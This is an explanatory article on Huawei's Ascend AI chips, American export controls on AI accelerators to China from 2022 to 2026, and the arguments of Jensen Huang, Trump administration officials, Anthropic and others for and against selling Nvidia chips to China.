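# Huawei's AI chips and the argument for selling American AI chips to China

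## Background: AI chips, Huawei and the American export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of its most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors designed to train and run AI models. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the AI chips in use around the world. Its main Chinese rival is Huawei, a telecommunications and electronics group from Shenzhen that sells AI chips under the name Ascend.

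American governments have tightened, loosened and again tightened their limits on AI chip exports to China, and much of the dispute over them now concerns Huawei. Those who want to sell more American chips to China make what is called the Huawei argument, that a ban gives Huawei the Chinese market, and with it the customers and money to become a rival everywhere else. Opponents answer that Huawei cannot make enough chips to fill the gap, so every American chip sold to China adds to the country's computing power. Both sides rely on technical facts about how companies make AI chips, and the American rules target particular parts of that process.

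### What is inside an AI chip

The word "chip" can mean a single piece of processed silicon, called a die, or the finished device, which holds several dies in one package. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI hardware, describes the finished device as two main components on a common base. Logic dies (processor dies) do the arithmetic, and beside them sits high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of ordinary memory dies. The base, called an interposer, is usually another piece of silicon, with dense copper wiring that carries data between memory and processor along thousands of parallel paths. Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H100 and H200, joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM in this way.

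How much arithmetic a logic die can do depends first on how many transistors fit on it. A process node is a generation of chipmaking technology, named in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser transistors. The best process that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, runs in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. The process Taiwan's TSMC will use for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million. A die of 400 square millimetres would therefore hold roughly 45 billion transistors on SMIC's process and 90 billion on TSMC's.

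A designer limited to the less dense process can make the die larger, but only up to about 850 square millimetres, and larger dies are more likely to be defective. Defects fall on a silicon wafer more or less at random, so the chance that a die has none shrinks exponentially with its area. The dies are about 665 square millimetres in Huawei's 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, and about 400 in its successor, the Ascend 950. If a factory leaves one defect for every five square centimetres, about 26% of dies of the larger size will have no defects, compared with about 45% of the smaller. (Makers can use some flawed dies by switching off the damaged part.) Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose the smaller size to improve yield, the share of dies that work. A designer can also put more dies into each package, but assembly is then harder and a failed package wastes more good silicon.

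Memory speed matters because a chip's arithmetic units sit idle when data reach them too slowly. A language model handles a request in two stages. During prefill it processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory. During decode it produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers set in training, again. If the weights fill 100 gigabytes, a chip that reads 4 terabytes a second can read them all 40 times a second. A chip that reads 1.6 terabytes a second can do so only 16 times, however fast its processor is.

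Those are the speeds of the two versions of the Ascend 950, which use the same processor die. The 950PR, for prefill, has 128 gigabytes of a slower memory that Huawei can get more easily, and the 950DT has 144 gigabytes of faster memory. This lets Huawei use its scarce HBM where bandwidth matters most. Training also requires fast links between chips, because it spreads a model over tens of thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, and the speed of those links limits the whole system.

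### Counting computing power

Chips differ so much in computing power that counting units is not very informative. The American export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. The Ascend 950DT does about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 8,000. Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, does about twice as many, for a TPP of about 16,000.

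Dividing a chip's TPP by the H100's gives its speed in H100-equivalents. An Ascend 950 counts as half an H100-equivalent, so a data centre with 1,500 of them has 750. Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, does 13,500 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore about 54,000, or 3.4 H100-equivalents, which is nearly seven times that of an Ascend 950.

Counting chips in H100-equivalents is convenient, but it leaves out memory and software. The 950PR and the 950DT score the same, although the 950DT reads memory two and a half times as fast. Nvidia's H200 scores the same as the H100 because its main improvement is more and faster memory. Programs for Nvidia chips rely on CUDA, a software platform developers have used since 2007, while programs for Ascend chips rely on CANN, Huawei's newer equivalent. Epoch AI judges that CANN's immaturity leaves Ascend chips further below their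 specified performance than Nvidia's, so the measure probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips relative to Nvidia's.

### The companies

Nvidia designs its accelerators but does not manufacture them. TSMC makes the logic dies, and SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, has been the most prominent advocate of selling American AI chips to China.

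Huawei began in 1987 as a maker of telephone equipment. It also designs chips, and until 2020 it relied on TSMC to make the most advanced of them, including the first Ascend accelerators. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, a list of organisations that nobody may supply with controlled American goods without a licence. That stopped American suppliers but left TSMC largely free to keep making Huawei's designs in Taiwan. In May 2020, and more broadly that August, the department extended the licence requirement to chips made abroad for Huawei with American software or machinery, which every advanced chip factory depends on. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and made its last shipments to the company in September 2020.

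The export controls did not completely cut Huawei off from foreign chips and memory. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, and Epoch AI reports that Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both in 2024 and 2025. It expects Huawei to use up that stock in 2026. The current generation, the 950, depends much more on Chinese suppliers, as will the planned 960 and 970.

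Two of those suppliers, SMIC and CXMT, recur throughout the debate. SMIC, founded in Shanghai in 2000, is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. It makes the processor dies for Ascend. The United States also put SMIC on the Entity List, in December 2020. CXMT, from Hefei, is China's largest maker of memory chips and its main hope for a domestic supply of HBM. It already produces ordinary low-power memory in quantity, but was only starting to expand its HBM output in 2026.

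### The rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes the export rules, usually restricts a sale by requiring a licence rather than forbidding it outright, and announces how it will treat applications. An exporter should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial", while the outcome is open under "case-by-case review". Several of the changes below moved from one policy to the other.

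- 7 October 2022: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) imposed the first general controls on advanced AI chips for China. The same rule restricted the equipment for making such chips.
- 17 October 2023: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the chip limits, and a separate rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), tightened those on equipment. The chip rule replaced a test of how fast chips communicate with one of performance for each unit of silicon area, and so caught chips that Nvidia had slowed down for Chinese buyers.
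- 2 December 2024: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) put HBM under control for the first time and added more chipmaking equipment. It appeared in print on 5 December, and exporters had until the end of the month to comply with some of its provisions.
- 9 April 2025: The government informed Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to fit the 2023 limits. In July it reversed course and promised licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue.
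- 8 December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the conditions and took effect on 15 January 2026.
- 16 November 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) went on public display and took effect on 19 November. It extends the controls to chips in data centres abroad that Chinese companies use over the network.

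The H200 rule replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for any chip with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of about 16,000, while Blackwell chips such as the B300 are far above the limit. The chip must already be on sale in the United States. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are what the exporter claims.

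Another condition caps total shipments of a given chip to China and Macau at half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. If American buyers have taken a million H200s, Chinese buyers can have at most 500,000, and the cap barely rises once American buyers move to newer chips. The Chinese recipient must also screen its own customers and keep out unauthorised remote users. The relaxation covers only chips for use in China and Macau. The Bureau kept the presumption of denial for chips going to a Chinese company's data centre elsewhere, such as in Malaysia.

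Until November 2026, however, a Chinese company could often rent chips it could not buy and use them over a network, which the industry calls remote access. The rules covered the shipment of chips and did little to restrict who used them afterwards. The new rule requires a licence when an exporter knows that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that linked data centres count together, and that chips already installed come under the rule if their use changes. Twelve million TPP equals only about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips.

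Data centres that already served Chinese companies above that level have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain a licence. Recommendation systems like those online shops and social networks run are exempt. The rule requires licences for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that chips will be sent on to China, but it exempts most shipments to American-owned companies there. It also formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that the government never enforced.

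### Bills before Congress

The executive branch made all of these decisions. The Commerce Department can allow or block chip exports without consulting Congress, and the policy swings of 2025 made many legislators want a say. They are seeking one through the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets military policy. The House of Representatives passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The Senate's version contained three chip bills by November (The Korea Times, 2026, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*), while the House text had no comparable provisions (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

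The AI Overwatch Act is the bill that most directly affects sales of finished chips. The version introduced in the House would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could use that time to block them. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the version now heading for the defence bill would also bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and write limits on remote access into law. Blackwell is a generation ahead of the H200, so that ban would not by itself end H200 sales. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location of exported accelerators, to catch smuggling. The Match Act deals with chipmaking equipment from allied countries. The separate Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House, would give the Commerce Department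 explicit authority over the rental of computing power.

The three bills gained momentum partly because of a scandal. In November 2026 Huang resigned after admitting to an affair with a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of working with Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Her former company, Megaspeed of Singapore, was an Nvidia customer under investigation for export violations. Nvidia reinstated Huang eleven days later, and on 3 December he testified at the Senate Banking Committee's *Protecting America’s AI Advantage* hearing. The same day, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to include the bills in the final defence package. People close to the negotiations told Eastland that Scott's approval was the last one the bills needed.

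The measures are not law yet. In early December negotiators had not yet released the final text, which both chambers must pass and the president must sign. The White House has signalled support for some of the measures, according to Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump’s truce*, though Trump himself remains reluctant to antagonise Beijing. A year earlier a similar proposal, the Gain AI Act, was dropped from the defence bill at the last stage after Nvidia, backed by the White House, lobbied against it. This time the measures look likely to pass.

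### Chip controls and equipment and memory controls

The rules restrict two different things, which are often confused. Chip controls limit the sale of finished accelerators to China. These include the limits on the H20 and H200 and, for the most part, the remote access rule, since a rented chip does the same work as a purchased one. Equipment and memory controls limit the sale of what China needs to make accelerators itself, especially high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the machines that print and etch circuits on silicon. The Bureau of Industry and Security makes the same distinction when it refers to China's ability both to purchase advanced chips and to manufacture them. The 2020 measures against Huawei also restricted manufacturing, by denying the company a foundry.

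Export controls on finished AI chips take effect faster than controls on chipmaking equipment. When the American government refuses a licence for accelerators, the buyer goes without them within months. A factory that cannot buy new machines still has its old ones and can often get more out of them at higher cost, as SMIC has done. SMIC has never had access to the most advanced printing machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light and which only the Dutch company ASML makes, so it prints fine patterns in several passes on older machines. Each extra pass slows the factory and raises its costs, and Epoch AI expects the method to take SMIC no further than a 5-nanometre equivalent until at least the end of the decade. Equipment controls also need foreign help because Dutch and Japanese companies make many of the essential machines, whereas Washington can directly regulate the American companies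 that design the leading accelerators.

The export controls treat HBM differently depending on how it is sold. A stack sold separately is a component, and the 2024 rule keeps it from Chinese chipmakers. The HBM inside an H200 is exported as part of a finished accelerator, under the chip rules. Selling China an H200 therefore delivers some of the memory that Huawei finds hardest to obtain, although Huawei cannot easily remove and reuse it.

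A government can loosen chip controls while keeping equipment controls, for example by allowing H200 sales but blocking every lithography machine, or do the reverse. The Huawei argument concerns chip controls. It is that Chinese companies will buy from Huawei if they cannot buy from Nvidia. How many chips Huawei can then deliver depends on its supply of dies and memory, which the equipment and memory controls hold down. If those controls fix Huawei's output, more customers mean longer queues and higher prices, and hardly any more chips. If the customers' money pays for Chinese machines and Chinese HBM that would otherwise have come later or not at all, refusing to sell finished chips has helped Huawei's output grow.

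## The case for selling American chips to China

People who want to sell more AI chips to China argue that when Nvidia cannot ship there, Huawei gains the customers Nvidia loses and grows stronger by serving them. On a call with investors in May 2025, a few weeks after Washington began to require a licence for the H20, Jensen Huang said, "Shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad and weakens America's ..." Members of the Trump administration back this argument, while Congress and the AI industry are divided over it, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, were the officials who made the case most openly in 2025.

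### The argument in five premises

Huang's statements between May 2025 and December 2026 fit together into one argument.

1. A ban leaves Huawei without its strongest competitor in China. Huang, in *‘I take full responsibility’*, the text of his remarks to House members on 1 December 2026, warned that restrictions on American suppliers can give companies such as Huawei "a protected home market".
2. The money and the users improve Huawei's products. With such a market, Huang said, these companies can build scale and "develop technologies and standards that compete with ours". Designing a chip costs about the same whether the maker sells ten thousand or a million, so a larger market pays for the next design sooner. Users also find the faults in CANN and write the parts it still lacks.
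3. Chinese developers leave CUDA. About half of the world's AI researchers are in China, Huang said in October 2025, in remarks that Fortune (2025) reported, and he thought it a mistake "to not have those researchers build AI on American technology". A team that has rewritten its programs for CANN would have to pay the cost of switching a second time to come back.
4. Huawei then sells abroad and sets standards there. Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run, could speed this up. Huang met members of the House behind closed doors in May 2025, and Benzinga carried a source's account of the worry: a Chinese open model closely tuned to Huawei's chips could create demand for those chips all over the world.
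5. A United States that sells keeps the revenue, the developers and the influence. If American technology is the global standard, Huang told the House members, Washington is better able "to shape who can access the most advanced technology".

Huang's precedent for all this is 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. Huawei became one of the world's largest suppliers of 5G equipment, and the United States had no comparable supplier of its own. The country cannot afford to repeat "the same mistake we made with 5G", he told the House members, and give up leadership in AI infrastructure to China. (Critics doubt that AI chips will follow the same path as phone networks.)

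The argument can hold even if Huawei's chips are worse than Nvidia's, because Huawei can still earn the money to develop better ones if it has the Chinese market to itself. Supporters accept that selling an H200 to a Chinese company gives that company more computing power this year, but they expect a stronger Huawei to be worse for the United States later on. How good this trade-off is depends on how much computing power China gains now, how much weaker Huawei ends up, and how much the next few years matter compared with the years after them.

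Two of the argument's premises are easier to challenge than the rest. One is that extra revenue would quickly improve Huawei's position, which is true only if Huawei is held back by a lack of money rather than a shortage of chipmaking machines and memory. The other is that American companies would keep their Chinese customers if Washington allowed the sales. That is true only if those customers are free to buy, and the Chinese government can restrict their purchases to protect Huawei's home market.

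### The H20 reversal, July 2025

In the week before the government reversed its decision on the H20, Huang met Trump in the Oval Office and told him that American chips should be the global standard. He also said that the United States was making a grave mistake by leaving the Chinese market to local rivals, according to Telegraph India's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*. Within days Nvidia announced that licences were coming.

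Lutnick and Sacks both defended the decision on CNBC on 15 July, but for different reasons. Lutnick wanted to keep China dependent on American technology. He said Washington should sell enough that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello 2025, *Lutnick*), meaning the chips and the software that runs on them. He said China was getting only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip. He acknowledged that the Chinese were "more than capable of building their own", as Quartz reported, and wanted the United States to stay one step ahead of what they could build so that they would keep buying.

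Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said the United States should not sell China its best chips, but that it was important to take market share from Huawei (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). These two aims are hard to reconcile. An outdated chip takes customers from Huawei only while Huawei's own chips are worse or hard to get, so as Huawei improves, Washington has to offer better chips to keep the same share.

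The Huawei argument was only one reason for the reversal. According to Newsio, Lutnick said the administration had linked the H20 sales to a deal over rare-earth magnets, whose supply China dominates.

Chinese leaders found his "addicted" remark insulting and told large technology companies to halt their H20 orders, Tom's Hardware reported, citing the Financial Times.

### The H200 approval, December 2025

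The H200 was a much bigger concession than the H20. Trump allowed the sales after concluding that they carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered comparably powerful AI systems, a person familiar with the discussions told Bloomberg for *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). The options ranged from exporting no AI chips to exporting everything, in order to flood the Chinese market and overwhelm Huawei. Nvidia had pushed to sell a version of its newer Blackwell chip, and some officials saw the H200 as the compromise, according to Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*.

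Officials were thinking of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system that joins 384 Ascend 910C accelerators. Axios' *What to know about Nvidia's Chinese competitors* (2025) reported that they judged it to perform on par with Nvidia's NVL72, which joins 72 Blackwell chips. Huawei was therefore using more than five accelerators for each one of Nvidia's, and to match Nvidia's performance across a whole country it would need to make them in enormous numbers. Officials thought it might, since they judged that Huawei could raise production of the 910C family far more quickly than earlier estimates had allowed, according to Outlook Business' *Trump Greenlights Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China to Counter Huawei*.

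This reasoning differs from Huang's. If Huawei already sells systems as good as Nvidia's, selling China the H200 does little harm, because it gives China little that it could not get at home. Huang claims the sale does some good, because Huawei will become a serious rival unless Nvidia competes with it in China. The more the officials were right about Huawei's quality and output, the less selling chips could do to prevent Huawei's rise, and the less reason Chinese companies had to prefer an H200. Both arguments can hold only if Huawei is close enough to Nvidia that refusing sales gains little, but far enough behind that Chinese buyers would still choose Nvidia.

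In public, the administration mostly gave other reasons. Tom's Hardware quoted White House spokesman Kush Desai on "ensuring the dominance of the American tech stack" without compromising national security. Aides said the policy would keep American buyers about 18 months ahead, Outlook Business reported. Trump argued that the sales would support American jobs and manufacturing, according to TechRadar's *Is the US afraid of Huawei?*, and he wrote on his social network that President Xi Jinping had responded positively.

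While officials were still weighing the decision, Huang told reporters that he had no idea whether China would accept the H200. The policy was meant to bring American competition into Huawei's home market, but four days after Trump announced it, Sacks, one of its backers, also doubted that China would let the chips in. According to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025), he said "They're rejecting our chips" and thought that China had seen through the strategy and preferred its own semiconductors.

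### Huang's case in 2026

In 2026 Huang began to say that what he had warned about had happened. In a spring interview he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero and that the decision to concede that market had "already largely backfired", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*. He thought the gains from selling clearly outweighed the worries about Chinese access, according to PC Gamer's *'In China we have now dropped to zero'*, which covered the same interview. In May he said that Huawei had had a record year, was "flourishing in our absence" and was already exporting its technology, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*.

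If Huang is right about Huawei, the first steps of his argument have come true. But he also said that the Chinese have all the chips they need, which weakens the case for a licence now, since Nvidia cannot win back customers who do not need its chips. However, Rui Ma of Tech Buzz China, who follows the Chinese technology industry, said in June that demand for AI chips there still exceeded supply, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). If she is right, Nvidia could still sell chips in China, though many would go to buyers whom Huawei cannot supply anyway.

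Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 over extramarital affairs, one of them with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia's chairman ruled out his return, but Trump pressed for it, and the board unanimously reinstated him on 23 November, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO amid pressure from Trump, investors*. While he was gone, ABC News reported, Nvidia announced that it was "no longer shipping" the H200 and some other chips to China, which stopped sales he had lobbied for. He next argued for the sales in Washington, in a closed session with House members on 1 December and a public Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December. At the hearing, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, read Huang his own 2025 line about shielding Chinese chipmakers and asked whether anyone had suggested to him by then that Alice Huang might have ties to Chinese intelligence.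 Huang said no, according to the transcript in Decoding Fox News's *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (2026). The suspicion is a reason to give Huang's word less weight, but it has no bearing on whether Huawei grows when Nvidia is absent. The House Intelligence Committee has asked Huang to a classified hearing on 9 December, and Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate committee behind closed doors on 17 December, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

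In his statement to the House members, Huang repeated the full argument, including the points about 5G and the protected home market, but added limits. "That does not mean every sale should be permitted," he said, because access to advanced technology carries risks and national security has to set the boundaries within which American companies compete. He also said America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. The conditions on H200 sales already include a version of this priority.

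Huang's concession is real but vague, because he named no chip or quantity that Washington should refuse. A year earlier he had told reporters that American companies should have "the best and the most and first" while China should be offered the most competitive chips possible, according to The Next Web. That statement would be acceptable to someone who wants to stop at the H200, to someone who wants to sell Blackwell, and to Lutnick, who described selling China the fourth-best chip.

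Two days later, in his opening statement to the Senate committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he did not mention Huawei or 5G. He repeated that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology and that America should be first in line. He added that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently," Nvidia's place in geopolitics. Under questioning, he said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China*. That admission makes any boundary harder to trust, and it also means that the ban has protected Huawei from Nvidia's competition less than the argument assumes.

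### Three claims and what would refute them

Advocates of selling American chips to China make three claims, often together: sales slow Huawei down, keep China dependent on American technology, and pay for American research. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

When Sacks spoke of taking Huawei's market share, he relied on the claim that American sales slow Huawei. That claim would be false if Huawei sells every chip it can make whether or not Nvidia competes. Suppose that Chinese companies want three million accelerators in a year, all of equal power, and Huawei can make one million. If Nvidia sells them a million, Huawei still sells its million, though perhaps at lower prices, and unfilled orders drop from two million to one million. If Huawei can make all three million, Nvidia's million sales replace a third of Huawei's. The case therefore depends heavily on the officials'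 judgement in December 2025 about 910C production. If they overestimated production, the H200s would mainly add to China's computing power.

The claim also fails if Beijing keeps Chinese companies from buying American chips, as Sacks complained it was doing. Huawei then has its protected market whether or not Washington allows the sales. A licence would help only if Chinese officials relented or enough companies found ways around them.

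Sacks has made an argument similar to Lutnick's claim about dependence, that access to American chips discourages Chinese companies from trying to match Nvidia, according to Parameter. Their argument would be wrong if Chinese developers moved to CANN even while they could buy Nvidia's chips, whether by choice or on orders. Stewart Baker, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, thinks China will build up its own chip industry regardless, Parameter reported. The evidence so far is mixed. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, released its V4 model in April 2026, three months after the H200 rule took effect, and adapted it to run on Ascend. Yet analysts say that training models like DeepSeek's still relies on Nvidia chips, according to ChinaTechNews. A company that keeps its programs working on both platforms still uses CUDA but can leave it at short notice, so it is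 less dependent than Lutnick hoped.

When Huang talks about influence, he also passes over a problem with dependence. Washington can use its control of the chips only by sometimes refusing to sell them, or by credibly threatening to, and each refusal gives Chinese buyers a reason to look for another supplier. After the reversals over the H20, a Chinese company planning a data centre in the summer of 2025 had good reason to wonder how long the latest decision would last. Washington has to keep the supply steady to keep China dependent, but doing so leaves it little to bargain with.

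The claim about research is mostly about money, because Nvidia pays for its next chips out of what it earns on the current ones. Huang told the Associated Press in June 2026 that the country should compete, grow its technology industry and "maximize our exports", and Trump's talk of jobs is a similar argument. The claim would be false if Nvidia spent as much on research without Chinese customers, or if it could have sold the same chips elsewhere. On present figures it looks like the weakest of the three claims. According to ChinaTechNews, Nvidia expected revenue of about $91 billion for May to July 2026, excluding any data-centre computing sales in China, up from nearly $82 billion the quarter before. A company growing at that rate is not short of money for research. The claim would become more plausible if demand in the rest of the world fell.

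### What Nvidia stands to gain

Nvidia could still earn a great deal in China. On the investor call in May 2025, Huang complained that a $50 billion Chinese AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry". TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia’s China market share fallen to zero* put the Chinese revenue that Nvidia could lose at $17 billion. That is about 8% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest financial year, which was almost $216 billion, and the whole $50 billion would be about 23%. With that much at stake, Huang would probably argue for sales whether or not they slowed Huawei, so his confidence adds little to the evidence, though he may be right.

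The US government would also profit from sales to China, receiving $4.25 billion if Nvidia sold $17 billion worth of H200s there. At the hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and of lobbying to kill the chip provisions in the previous year's defence bill. She also said that Trump apparently still owns tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock and that Lutnick's family evidently holds some as well (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

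## The case for keeping American chips out of China

People who want to keep American chips out of China argue that selling them does certain harm now, because Chinese buyers can use the chips right away. The stronger Huawei that Huang warns of is uncertain and years away, and they think Nvidia's sales won't determine whether it emerges. They include Republican and Democratic lawmakers, researchers at Washington think tanks, and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. In January 2026, days after the H200 rule took effect, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said shipping the chips was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO says selling advanced AI chips to China is ‘crazy’*.

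Their reasoning, put together, is this:

1. Computing power decides which country has the best AI, and the best AI has military uses.
2. China makes few AI chips because it lacks machines and memory. It does not lack customers.
3. American chips therefore add to China's computing power and take almost nothing from Huawei.
4. The Chinese government will pursue self-reliance whatever Washington sells.
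5. Chinese companies will use the chips to train and run models that compete with American ones.

The case depends mostly on the first two claims. If computing power mattered less, selling an H200 would be ordinary trade, and if Huawei could expand production whenever it found more customers, refusing to sell would help it grow.

### Why computing power counts for so much

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire argues that chips are the one large American advantage in AI. He thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in the other things a country needs to build AI, which are data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. A companion brief from the Council calls the chip controls the only American policy that can slow China's progress in AI. Tarun Chhabra (2025) of Anthropic made the same point to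 senators that month, but included chipmaking tools.

Amodei rests the claim on scaling laws, the finding that models improve steadily as developers use more computing power to train them. He illustrated this with invented numbers in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. A country with a tenth of the computing power would be one step behind.

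He was answering people who thought DeepSeek's cheap models had made chips less important. A trick that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the 40% model to $5 million, but a company that has $100 million still spends it all and gets a better model. Finding such tricks also takes chips, because researchers have to run experiments. OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint.

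Chinese models are not far behind American ones, which fits this account badly. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, put the American lead at "at least several months", which is little for a country with many times China's computing power. Anthropic says Chinese companies have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting them abroad, and using distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It accuses them of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those answers.

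The explanation is plausible, but if it is right, chip controls can do less. Distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, as Amodei wrote in a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, and he thinks it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American ones. So even a total ban on chips might leave the gap at a few months unless American companies also stop the distillation. Anthropic does think that a Chinese company needs a minimum amount of computing power to distil well.

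### The military concern

The simplest worry is that suppliers of the Chinese armed forces will buy the chips. Warren told the Senate hearing on 3 December that Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China, some of them to Chinese military companies, according to the transcript from Hendrix. Most of the public evidence is about export licences. The Hindustan Times' *Democrats demand answers on Trump's AI policy* cites a New York Times report that the Commerce Department had cleared exports to military contractors and blacklisted firms. Records released by Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, list approvals for 879,868 advanced chips from Nvidia and AMD between December 2025 and May 2026, according to RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026).

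Chips approved for sale may not have been delivered. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told the House committee in July that "very few" H200s had gone to China so far. Warren gave no dates for her figure, and she may have been counting older chips such as the H20.

Huang has not been able to reassure Congress. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority in *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he told interviewers on 1 December that he did not know the Chinese military used Nvidia chips and that he deferred to the government on military uses.

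Anthropic is more concerned that a civilian company will train a model on American accelerators and the army will then use the model. Anthropic says the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek's models this way, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. Screening the buyer, as the H200 rule requires, does little to prevent this, especially if the company publishes its model for anyone to download. Amodei's worst case, in the July statement, is that a Chinese lab trains a model in secret and gives it only to the army and the Ministry of State Security.

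How much that would matter depends on how powerful AI becomes. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei imagined a data centre doing the work of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each on military strategy, drones, weapons research and intelligence. He wrote that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. This scenario is an illustration and isn't based on an estimate. Anthropic's paper gives a more concrete example, the company's Claude Mythos Preview model from April 2026, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without help. If a Chinese company had been the first to build such a model, the Communist Party would have had it before anyone in the United States did.

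The DeepSeek example also weakens part of the concern, because those models reached the Chinese army while the controls were in force. Some military uses evidently need no more computing power than China can already get. A ban could at most keep China from being the first to use the most powerful systems, so the military argument again depends on the claim that computing power decides who builds them.

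### How much a sale would add

McGuire compared Huawei's output with a scenario in which Nvidia would send China three million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. Even on very generous assumptions, he expected Huawei's output in 2026 to be about 4% of Nvidia's. The first three million H200s alone would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split them equally, each would get 750,000, enough for a single data centre nearly three times as powerful as Colossus, the xAI site in Memphis that McGuire took as the largest then running.

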